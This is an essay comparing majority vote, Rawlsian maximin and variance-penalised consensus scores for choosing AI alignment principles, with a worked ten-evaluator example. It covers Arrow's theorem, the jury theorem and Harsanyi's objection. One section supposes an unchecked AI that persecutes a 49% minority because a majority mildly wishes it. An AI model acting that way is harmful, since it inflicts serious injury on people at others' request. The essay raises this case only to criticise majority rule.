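# Aggregating human preferences for AI alignment: majority vote, Rawlsian maximin and consensus scores compared

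## What does it mean to choose one guidepost from many people's judgements?

Preference aggregation turns many people's judgements into one collective choice. In AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, developers need it when they ask more than one person how a system should behave and the answers differ. For example, hundreds of people may have differing views on whether a chatbot should offer opinions about abortion. If the chatbot is to follow a single written principle, the developer needs a rule for selecting that principle from people's judgements, and different rules can select different principles.

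Social choice theory studies such rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes or judgements, into collective outputs. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda worked on the problem in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form in 1951. Majority voting, the most familiar rule, adopts the option that more than half of the people prefer. Maximin, which John Rawls made prominent in philosophy, compares options by the support each gets from its least supportive judge and adopts the one where that support is highest. A consensus score takes an option's average support and subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the judges.

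The evaluators are the people whose judgements count. They judge candidates, which may be draft principles, items in a grading rubric, statements or sample answers. The winning candidate becomes the guidepost, the single reference for the system's behaviour. An evaluator's support level is how strongly he or she backs a candidate. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, distinguishes a social welfare function, which returns a full collective ranking, from a social choice function, which returns one winner. Choosing a guidepost requires only a social choice function.

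Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue for bringing this theory to AI in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper that draws on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They observe that developers already aggregate people's judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs, merges conflicting opinions by a rule that few people have examined. A written list of principles for a model leaves open who contributes and how their contributions are combined. Conitzer and colleagues expect a deliberately chosen rule to produce fairer systems, because more people's input counts. They also expect better answers to factual questions and wider acceptance of the result. They warn that an improvised rule may marginalise large groups and cause conflict between them.

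This paper is a research agenda. The wider acceptance it describes is a prediction, and it recommends no particular rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) restates the agenda's core as the claim that disagreement is irreducible, so there is no single "true" preference. Accepting that claim doesn't settle how to combine people's judgements. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as unclear what should replace standard RLHF.

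### When one answer has to serve everyone

Some decisions affect many people and cannot be varied for each of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues use kidney allocation as one of their test cases, where an algorithm cannot give the same kidney to a different patient for each evaluator. Written standards face a milder version of this constraint. In constitutional AI, a language model critiques and compares outputs against a list of principles, and a principle that both permits and forbids advice on drug doses gives the model no guidance. A rubric item, which is one entry in the checklist a grader uses to score answers, also needs a single wording, as does the default answer a chatbot gives to a user it knows nothing about.

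In other cases, answers can vary. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to accommodate disagreement, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies all three to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, presents the supported positions together: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. A steerable model reasons from a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility. A distributional model gives each answer as often as the population does, so if half the residents want broad expansion, half of its replies favour it.

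Sorensen and colleagues warn of a problem with each approach. Listing several views can create false balance, steering can reduce groups to stereotypes, and a model that mirrors a population will repeat its harmful opinions as often as people hold them. A model can also match the population as a whole while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates gets the overall share exactly right but is badly wrong about both groups.

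In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey further options, including a separate reward model (a model that scores outputs for use in training) for each segment of the population, and personalisation for individual users. They note that such personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. Conitzer and colleagues consider lotteries over answers, rules that select several winners, and separate AI systems for separate groups, though systems with different goals might conflict.

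All these proposals respond to the worry that a single answer misdescribes the people whose judgements produced it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that one moderate answer can hide clusters of judgement that rest on incompatible values. That seems right, but the alternatives move aggregation to another step more than they remove it. Somebody still has to decide which positions are reasonable enough to list, or which perspectives a user may select. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum threshold of support, which is also an aggregation rule.

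### Ten evaluators, four candidates

In an invented example, ten evaluators rate four candidate principles, P, Q, R and S, from 0 (no support) to 10 (full support). The evaluators fall into three blocs, and everyone within a bloc gives the same ratings. Bloc A has six members, bloc B has three, and bloc C has one.

| Candidate | Bloc A (6) | Bloc B (3) | Bloc C (1) | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean minus variance |
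|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6.6 | 1 | 17.64 | −11.04 |
| Q | 8 | 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 2 | 3.24 | 4.16 |
| R | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6.2 | 5 | 3.36 | 2.84 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.9 | 4 | 0.09 | 4.81 |

Evaluator i gives candidate x the rating uᵢ(x), and there are n evaluators. The mean rating is m(x) = Σ uᵢ(x) / n. The variance is v(x) = Σ (uᵢ(x) − m(x))² / n, the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. For Q, the mean is (6 × 8 + 3 × 8 + 1 × 2) / 10 = 7.4. Nine ratings are 0.6 above the mean and one is 5.4 below, so the variance is (9 × 0.36 + 29.16) / 10 = 3.24. The variance-penalised consensus score is m(x) − λv(x), where the constant λ (lambda) sets how much disagreement lowers the score. With λ = 1, the rules lead to the following choices.

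| Rule | Adopts the candidate with | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | more than half of the first places | P (6 of 10) |
| Average | the highest m(x) | Q (7.4) |
| Maximin | the highest minimum of uᵢ(x) | R (5) |
| Variance-penalised consensus score | the highest m(x) − v(x) | S (4.81) |

P also beats every rival in a pairwise majority vote, by seven to three against Q and by six to four against each of R and S, which makes it the Condorcet winner. S is the oddest choice of the four, since no evaluator rates it above R and four rate it below. Real ratings may not separate the rules this clearly, but when the rules do pick different winners, the ratings alone can't determine which candidate ought to win.

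S also illustrates the complaint about moderate answers. The group disagreed sharply about P, rating it 10, 1 and 3, but their ratings of 5, 5 and 4 for S make their opinions look mild and similar.

### What evaluators can report

Developers seldom have a table as complete as this one. Their data depends on what they asked, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a good question should be natural to answer, informative about people's values, and usable in training.

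First choices give the least information about people's preferences. The ten evaluators' first choices are six for P and four for R, which doesn't show that nine of the ten rate Q at 8. The winner can also depend on how the list of candidates was drawn up. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group of diners, 52% of whom prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Suppose the option with the most first choices wins, and the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options. If its supporters split evenly, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Near-duplicates like these are common among chatbot answers.

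Rankings add the order of the remaining candidates. Bloc B's ranking is R, Q, S, P, and with everyone's rankings one can hold a vote between any two candidates. Rankings don't show how much a bloc prefers one candidate to another. Bloc B prefers R to Q by one point and Q to P by seven, but its ranking shows only that it prefers R to Q and Q to P.

Evaluators approve or reject each candidate, and the winner depends on the lowest rating they approve. If all ten approve whatever they rate at 5 or more, R wins with ten approvals. If the threshold is 6, Q wins with nine, and if it is 9, P wins with six.

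Ratings carry the most information, but they encourage exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, an evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and suspects that two others will give it a 6. An honest 3 produces an average of 5, but a 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to the evaluator's view. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way. Rankings have a similar problem, because every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

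### Arrow's theorem and comparisons between people

Arrow showed how little rankings can deliver, even though they might seem the safest input because they require no assumption about how strongly anyone feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) begins with three people who rank three options, X, Y and Z. One ranks them XYZ, another YZX and the last ZXY. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

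Arrow asked whether another procedure could avoid this problem. He required it to handle any combination of individual rankings and always return a ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must put them in that order. No one person may dictate the result. The collective order of two options must depend only on how people order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three or more options, no procedure meets all of these conditions. According to Conitzer and colleagues, a similar theorem holds when the procedure only has to name a winner.

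People disagree about how much this matters. Some follow the political scientist William Riker and conclude that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. Others reply that it was a mistake to demand all of the conditions, and they usually relax independence. That allows many methods, which can elect different options. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX. The Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it, elects Z with 25 points to 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and then elects X by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs, a method that breaks circles by ignoring the narrowest majority, elects Y. Stanford's chapter concludes that the choice of method is itself a value judgement.

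Another way to escape Arrow's result is to give the procedure more information than rankings. Arrow admitted only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen relaxed that restriction and found that more rules became available. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information of this kind the most promising escape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relying on rankings alone is easier to justify when the procedure is a way of voting than when it is a way of measuring welfare. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, contends that comparing utility between people is legitimate in voting theory too. This dispute matters for choosing a guidepost, which looks partly like an election and partly like an assessment of who will gain and lose.

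One can test how much comparability each rule needs by changing the ratings in ways that ought not to matter and checking whether the winner changes.

Majority rule depends only on how each person ranks the options. Each evaluator could use a different scoring scale, and P would still win as long as everyone's ranking stayed the same.

Maximin requires rating levels to mean the same thing across people, because it has to identify who is worst off. Suppose that the one member of bloc C is a harsh marker whose ratings all run 4 points too low. The corrected ratings for P, Q, R and S are 7, 6, 9 and 8. The minimums become 1, 6, 5 and 5, and maximin switches from R to Q. The average still selects Q, since the correction adds 0.4 to every mean. However, maximin does not depend on the size of the gaps between ratings. If every original rating is squared, maximin still selects R, while the average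 switches from Q to P, with means of 58.0 for Q and 61.2 for P.

Averaging people's scores works only if one point from one person counts for as much as one point from another. People can still start from different baselines.

The variance penalty requires more than either, because everyone must use the same fixed scale. If the survey had run from 0 to 5 and every evaluator had halved every rating, their opinions would be unchanged. But the means would be halved and the variances quartered, so with λ still at 1 the consensus score would now favour Q, at 2.89, over S, at about 2.43. A value of λ can therefore be interpreted only alongside the rating scale.

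*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who automate the sharing of resources such as power grids, gives these observations a formal basis. It requires independence, continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, then identifies which rules remain possible under each assumption about comparability. If only levels are comparable and people are treated equally, the rule must depend on a single position in the order, such as the worst-off or the median person. Adding a requirement of equity leaves only maximin. If only units are comparable, the rule must be a weighted sum, which becomes the plain sum if everyone counts equally. If both levels and units are comparable, a rule may combine the average with a term for inequality, provided that the term grows in proportion to the ratings. This rules out variance, which grows with their square.

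If each person's scale has meaning only for that person, dictatorship is the only rule left. Relaxing independence to allow a fixed benchmark also makes the Nash product possible, which multiplies together everyone's gains over that benchmark. Hall and colleagues advise designers to state which comparisons they rely on. This is sensible advice for anyone who publishes a survey on a scale of 0 to 10, because it is easy to treat one person's 5 as equal to another's without deciding to.

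### Errors about a fact, or differences of value

Even when ratings are comparable, they may measure different things. Suppose the four candidates are answers to a question about a drug dose, and the evaluators are rating accuracy. One answer is the most accurate, and the ratings are noisy estimates of accuracy. Majority voting then has a strong argument in its favour, which goes back to Condorcet. If eleven people independently choose between two answers and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 people, it is right about 98% of the time. Maximin is a poor rule here because it judges each answer by its lowest rating, which may well be the most mistaken. Penalising variance has some appeal as caution, since scattered ratings suggest that the question was hard to judge. But an average becomes more reliable as independent ratings are added,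 and the penalty does not shrink to match.

Now suppose that the candidates are principles about how a chatbot should discuss abortion. Bloc C's rating of 2 for Q now shows how Q looks to someone who will have to live with it. The rating is no longer likely to be a misreading, and nine other ratings of 8 do not correct it. Maximin therefore becomes a serious proposal. Majority rule needs a different defence, as a fair way to settle a dispute that has no correct answer.

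Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for people who label training data. They may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, in which case the designers may overrule them at will. They may supply evidence. Or they may have some authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system behaves. When labellers supply evidence about objective facts, Coyne finds a simple majority label defensible on Condorcet's reasoning. When the evidence is about community standards, the spread of opinion is the fact to be measured, so a percentage records it better than a yes or a no. When labellers have authority, majority rule is the customary default, but it has to be justified on grounds of fairness.

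The distinction also affects the questions a developer asks. A developer who asks "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" is collecting evidence, while one who asks "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" is asking evaluators to make a decision. Checking how far evaluators agree makes sense if they are all judging the same fact, but it makes very little sense if they represent a divided public. Halpern and colleagues report that standard training methods treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. This approach has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

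The pattern of ratings offers a clue to whether people disagree because of errors or because of different values. Independent errors would scatter the ratings, but six people rate P at 10 and three rate it at 1. That looks like a difference of values, although shared misinformation could produce the same pattern.

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that choosing values for AI means finding principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than identifying the true moral theory and programming it in. He suggests that people might vote on these principles but leaves open how the vote should work. He notes that people in the past accepted serious injustices, which is a reason not to treat wide acceptance as proof of fairness.

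Many candidates mix the two kinds of question. A principle about vaccines may contain one claim about what the evidence shows and another about how hard a chatbot should press a reluctant user. Coyne recommends separating such claims and collecting judgements on each differently. Relevant experts could assess the evidence, and a representative sample of the public could decide how hard to press.

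## What does majority voting select, and whom does it leave out?

People use "majority vote" for three different ways of counting. A candidate has an absolute majority when more than half of the evaluators put it first. It has a plurality when it has more first places than any rival, even if that is far less than half. It wins by pairwise majority, which makes it the Condorcet winner, when it beats every rival in a head-to-head vote. A candidate with an absolute majority also wins by the other two methods, so P, with six first places out of ten in the worked example, wins by all three.

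When no option has an absolute majority, different voting methods can pick different winners. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of voters rank X first and Y second. The other 66% rank X last, and half of them favour Y while half favour Z. X wins under plurality voting, but Y is the Condorcet winner because it wins every head-to-head vote, beating X by 66 to 34 and Z by 67 to 33. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that a language model should return the answer a majority prefers, and the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, because such an answer best reflects the population's interests. The best arguments for majority rule support only part of that claim.

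### Two candidates and equal votes

With two candidates the three counts coincide, and majority rule has a very strong defence. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible set of votes.
- It treats voters alike, so exchanging two people's ballots changes nothing.
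- It treats candidates alike, so if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- It responds to votes. If one person moves towards a candidate that was tied or ahead, that candidate wins.

*A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen, 2009), a set of slides about May's paper, goes through the short proof. Because voters count alike, only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the numbers are equal and X wins. If everyone reverses their vote, Y must win. But the numbers have not changed, so X must win again, which is a contradiction. Equal numbers must therefore give a tie. One more vote for X must break the tie in X's favour, and further votes for X cannot undo that.

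Anyone who rejects majority rule between two draft principles therefore has to give up one of the conditions. Counting one person's vote twice treats voters unequally, and demanding two-thirds support for a change favours the existing principle. Requiring unanimity before either side can win makes the rule unresponsive, since one extra vote usually leaves a tie in place. There can be good reasons for such departures, such as the presumption of innocence in a criminal jury trial.

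May thought his result would extend to more than two candidates, because a group could build up its choice from votes on pairs. Arrow replied that this works only if the pairwise results are consistent with one another. He pointed out that with three or more candidates, plurality and adding up rank positions also satisfy May's conditions, so the theorem no longer singles out one rule.

### Cycles

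Suppose three evaluators are deciding whether a chatbot should refuse questions about drug doses, answer them with a warning, or answer them in full. The first is cautious and ranks the options in that order. The second prefers the warning, then the full answer, then refusal. The third wants a full answer but thinks an answer with a warning is worse than none, so she ranks refusal second and the warning last.

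The result is a majority cycle. Refusal beats the warning, the warning beats the full answer, and the full answer beats refusal, each by two to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. If the developer holds two votes in a row, the candidate left out of the first vote wins the second, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the guidepost.

The cycle depends on the third evaluator's dislike of hedging. If she had ranked the warning second, all three rankings would fit a line running from refusal to a full answer, and each person would like candidates less the further they were from that person's favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that such "single-peaked" preferences cannot produce a cycle. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner, which here would be the warning. Discussion may help a group to see a question along a single line.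 Evidence from deliberative polls, which record opinions before and after a discussion, fits this idea, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the idea needs further testing.

How often cycles occur depends on how opinions are distributed. If every possible ranking is equally likely, cycles become more common as voters and candidates are added, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Rare cycles would still be a problem for a reward model, because its scores always form a consistent order. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) concludes that reward models cannot capture cyclic preferences.

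### Many evaluators and one right answer

Condorcet's jury theorem is an argument for majority voting on factual questions. It assumes that each evaluator is more likely than not to find the correct answer, and that their errors are independent. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand and the evaluators are equally competent, no other rule is more likely to select the correct answer.

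Each assumption matters. Eleven evaluators who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the question invites a common misconception, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding more such evaluators lowers that further. If the eleven instead take their opinions from three independent commentators, each right 60% of the time, with four, four and three followers, their majority is right about 65% of the time, the same as a vote among the three commentators.

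Shared evidence has a similar effect. If a fluent answer with an invented citation misleads nearly everyone who reads it, a thousand readers will do little better than ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that under realistic assumptions the group's accuracy levels off below 100%, for example at the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. It also cites Franz Dietrich's argument that one can never have evidence for both of Condorcet's assumptions, competence and independence, at once.

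None of this helps with a dispute about values, in which six votes to three would only show which bloc is larger.

### Strong objections count the same as mild preferences

Majority rule can be defended in such disputes too. If each person gains one unit of benefit when the candidate they voted for wins, and nothing otherwise, majority rule disappoints the fewest people and produces the largest total benefit. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, showed that when stakes differ, weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake produces the highest total.

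In the worked example, voters have very different stakes in the choice between P and Q. Each of the six members of bloc A gains 2 points if P wins instead of Q, and the one member of bloc C gains 1. The three members of bloc B rate P at 1 and Q at 8, so each loses 7 points if P wins. P wins by seven votes to three, but if votes are weighted by stakes, Q wins by 21 to 13.

Ignoring stakes has some advantages, because nobody gains by exaggerating and the developer doesn't have to compare one person's ratings with another's. The drawback is greatest when the same people keep losing. If a developer puts twenty principles to a vote and the blocs divide the same way each time, bloc B loses all twenty, although it makes up 30% of the group.

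### Near-copies and tactical votes

A majority can also lose when near-copies split its votes, as the two floors of the Chinese restaurant did. Suppose someone adds P′, which differs from P by one word, and bloc A's first choices split three to three. R still has four first places from blocs B and C, so it now wins under plurality, although nobody has changed their mind about P or R. Under pairwise majority, P and P′ each beat R by six to four, so one of them wins or the two tie. Instant runoff also avoids the problem, because it eliminates one copy and transfers its votes to the other. Under plurality, a participant who dislikes P and may submit drafts has a reason to submit a near-copy of it.

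The three people who prefer P′ can vote for P instead, which restores bloc A's victory. Supporters of Ralph Nader did much the same in the 2000 US presidential election when they voted for Al Gore to keep out George W. Bush. This temptation is hard to remove. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers any rule that accepts every possible ranking, always picks one winner and could elect at least three different candidates. Unless such a rule makes one person a dictator, someone will sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

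The theorem does not apply to majority voting between two candidates, since nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. It also does not apply to pairwise majority voting when preferences are single-peaked. In other cases, the risk of tactical voting depends on how well voters can predict how others will vote. Annotators who compare two answers at a time probably can't predict this well, but participants in a public consultation that publishes running totals can do so more easily.

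*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) proves that every rule that always elects a candidate ranked first by more than half of the voters is open to obvious manipulation by groups. A majority can elect any candidate by agreeing to rank that candidate first. The paper also cites a 1988 result by the economist Hervé Moulin that, with four or more candidates, any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner sometimes gives a voter a better outcome for not voting.

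### Safe, helpful and withheld

Besides asking evaluators to vote between rival candidates, developers ask them linked questions about a single answer, and the majority views on these questions can contradict one another. Suppose three evaluators all agree that a chatbot should give an answer if and only if it is both safe and helpful.

| | Is it safe? | Is it helpful? | Should the chatbot give it? |
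|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second evaluator | Yes | No | No |
| Third evaluator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator is consistent, but the group judges the answer safe and helpful and still judges that the chatbot should withhold it, which breaks the policy all three accept. List (2013), in *Notes to Social Choice Theory*, mentions a legal version called the "doctrinal paradox", in which a legal doctrine takes the place of the policy. Conitzer and colleagues count such logically inconsistent conclusions among the risks of naively combining people's feedback.

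A developer can restore consistency by holding fewer votes. If the three evaluators vote only on safety and helpfulness, and the policy determines the outcome from those votes, the chatbot gives the answer. If they vote only on whether to give the answer, the chatbot withholds it. The outcome then depends on which questions the developer chooses, even though the evaluators' opinions stay the same. Rubrics that score safety and helpfulness as separate items take the first approach.

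Stanford's chapter describes a related difficulty with treating helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as separate issues. Treating them separately works if people's preferences about one do not depend on the others, but they often do, because a very helpful answer may carry some risk of harm.

### Averaging people's moral preferences

One might average everyone's preferences instead of counting votes, in the hope of giving minorities more influence. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined such a method for self-driving cars, which Noothigattu and colleagues had proposed in 2018. The method used data from the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident, such as killing several young passengers or two elderly pedestrians. It would infer from each person's choices how much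 weight they give to each feature of an outcome, then average the weights across the population. The car would choose whichever outcome scored higher using the averaged weights.

Feffer and colleagues model a population with a majority and a minority, and assume that everyone within a group has the same weights. They represent each set of weights as an arrow of fixed length, so the groups differ only in the direction of their arrows. They then calculate how often the minority's preferred outcome is chosen when the groups disagree.

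Even if everyone reports honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of these disputes than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups' values diverge. By their formula, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes when the two arrows are at right angles, and about 13% when they are 150 degrees apart, close to direct opposition.

Strategic reporting makes the result worse for the minority. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that pulls the average exactly onto its own true preferences. Feffer and colleagues find that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group could do better by changing only its own report. No stable outcome exists if the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed.

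The result for strategic reporting describes an incentive. It assumes that people know the sizes of the groups and can report their weights directly, whereas participants in the Moral Machine only answered dilemmas. The result for honest reporting is more worrying because it doesn't depend on anyone acting strategically, though real groups are less uniform than those in the model.

One alternative is to take the median of each weight. This removes the incentive to misreport in this model, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Another is to draw one person at random and use that person's weights. This also rewards honesty, and a 30% minority would prevail in 30% of disputes on average. Critics object that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else.

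### A solid majority and a powerful AI

In an extreme thought experiment, an AI can carry out whatever it decides, and it always chooses the Condorcet winner based on the preferences of billions of people. Suppose 51% of them agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That outcome beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI must bring it about, however strongly the minority objects.

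Condorcet's criterion comes from the theory of elections, where winners hold limited offices and oppression takes a lot of effort and resources. A narrow majority with only a weak desire to persecute its neighbours won't risk a civil war to do it. A sufficiently powerful AI could let that majority persecute them with little risk or effort.

People who win one vote often lose the next, which gives them a reason for restraint. Real majorities also do not agree about everything, but the argument only requires that some majority prefe​rs the cruel outcome to each alternative. Replacing the Condorcet criterion with plurality does not help, because plurality also elects whatever 51% put first. The argument depends most on the assumption that the AI's power is unchecked. A chatbot's guidepost is less dangerous because people can complain about it, sue the company or use another product.

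The most direct reply is to set certain rights beforehand and exclude any candidate that violates them. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), which argues that social preferences cannot guide an AI where society genuinely disagrees, points to work on such rights-based approaches. This would stop the 51% as long as the rights cover the harm in question and the majority cannot amend them. Somebody still has to choose the rights, and doing so by simple majority vote would bring back the original problem.

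Rights can also conflict with what everyone wants. In an example from Amartya Sen, Prude would most like nobody to read a scandalous book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, although both would have preferred the reverse. Stanford's chapter calls preferences about other people's affairs "nosy" and notes that they are very common in content moderation. Still, protection against a hostile majority seems worth an occasional result that everybody dislikes.

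Another reply is to require a supermajority. A two-thirds threshold stops a majority of 51% but not one of 67%, and it favours whatever is already in place. P beats Q seven to three and R six to four, so P could replace Q as the existing guidepost but could not replace R. If the current arrangement harms a minority, the threshold makes it harder to replace.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) builds on Moulin's work to develop a more targeted protection, which lets a group block a share of the candidates proportional to its size. Under Moulin's original version, bloc B could block one of the four candidates in the worked example and would block P. Bloc A could block two and would block R and S. That leaves Q, which nine of the ten evaluators rate at 8. But the protection depends on the list of candidates. A 49% minority can block just under half of them, so if the majority filled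 more than half of the list with variations on one cruel plan, one of those variations could still be selected.

Lotteries are the remaining reply, and their effect depends on their design. *Jackpot!* proposes lotteries for cases where people disagree, but it still requires the model to return a majority's favourite, so the 51% would always get their way. Drawing one person at random and adopting their favourite outcome would give the minority a 49% chance of winning, so both sides would have a reason to compromise before the draw. But the people with the cruellest aims would have the most bargaining power, since everyone else would concede a great deal to make them drop their plans.

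The stakes are much lower for a chatbot. If it chose between P and R by a new random draw for each conversation, it would apply P in 60% of conversations and R in 40%, but it would no longer have a single standard to follow.

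## What does Rawlsian maximin protect, and at what cost?

Under maximin, the 51% who want an AI to persecute everyone else would not get their way, because their victims would rate that outcome at 0 and any alternative that everyone rated above 0 would beat it. This would be true however large the majority was. Nobody has to identify in advance which minority needs protection, because the lowest rating can come from any evaluator. In the worked example, maximin selects R, which nobody rates below 5, over the majority's favourite, P, which three people rate at 1.

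In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own wealth, class, talents or beliefs. He called this situation the original position and the missing knowledge a veil of ignorance. He argued that they would settle on two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024) quotes in full. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities if everyone has a fair chance of reaching the better positions and if the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. People usually have this last condition, the difference principle, in mind when they call maximin Rawlsian, though Rawls did not apply maximin to ratings.

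Rawls used the difference principle to judge a society's main institutions, which he called the basic structure. He compared them by the share of basic goods, such as income, wealth and opportunity, that people in the worst-off position can expect. Philosophers disagree about whether private companies belong to the basic structure. Some include only institutions with legal powers of coercion, while others include any institution that affects people profoundly enough. On the second view, a widely used AI system might qualify.

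Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* applies the original position to AI. He expects people behind the veil of ignorance to choose different principles for a company's consumer service than for AI that takes on public functions in education, healthcare and welfare. For advanced AI, a strong egalitarian principle would require the greatest benefit to the least well off. This principle concerns what an AI system does for people, so it could itself be one of the candidate principles. A developer could adopt it by majority vote, and could also aggregate preferences by maximin and adopt a principle that does nothing for the poor.

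### From the worst off to the least satisfied

Maximin over ratings protects whoever gives the lowest rating, and that person need not be badly off in any other way. Suppose one candidate policy has a chatbot explain to tenants how to contest an eviction. A tenant about to lose her home rates it 7, and a landlord with a dozen flats rates it 2. Both give a 4 to a rival policy that refers every legal question to a lawyer. Maximin selects the rival because of the landlord's low rating, whereas the difference principle would give priority to the tenant's prospects.

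Ratings also reflect temperament and expectations. The one member of bloc C rates nothing above 5, perhaps because all four candidates would harm her, or only because she is hard to please. Someone who has learned to expect little may rate a bad principle at 6, and maximin will then not protect them.

One can still defend using the minimum rating by arguing that a shared standard should be tolerable to everyone who has to live with it. This argument is about acceptance, so it cannot rely on Rawls's argument about shares of goods.

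### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's reply

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions whenever it differs much from maximising the average. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago that she would have to fly to, at some risk of dying in a crash. Under maximin she must take the local job, however small the risk, because the worst outcome of the other choice is death, and the same reasoning would rule out ever crossing a street.

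Harsanyi gives the example of a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. The drug would cure one patient, who is otherwise healthy, and give the other, who is dying of cancer, a few more months. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate of the two. He is most disturbed by the absolute priority the principle gives to the worst-off person, whose smallest gain outweighs any loss to any number of others.

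The same priority applies to ratings. Suppose nine evaluators rate a candidate at 10 and a tenth rates it at 4, while all ten rate a rival at 5. Maximin selects the rival, so one person gains a point and nine people lose five points each. It would still select the rival if nine million people lost five points each. The losses are smaller in the worked example, where choosing R over Q takes three points from each of the six members of bloc A, but gives one point to each member of bloc B and three to the member of bloc C.

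Rawls replied in 1974, before Harsanyi's paper appeared in print. As Harsanyi quotes him, maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi answered in a postscript that his examples have nothing to do with scale, since a whole society must also decide whether to give scarce medical care to those who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He also asked how many people it takes to turn a micro question into a macro one. That question does not seem to count against Rawls, who singled out the basic structure of society for its effect on people's life prospects, not for the number of people involved. The medical example is harder to dismiss, because a health system shapes those prospects.

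Neither Harsanyi nor Rawls offers much help to a developer choosing a principle. Harsanyi argues that maximin is a poor basis for morality. Rawls defends it for a society's main institutions, but a chatbot's policy on eviction advice looks more like the small-scale questions he set aside.

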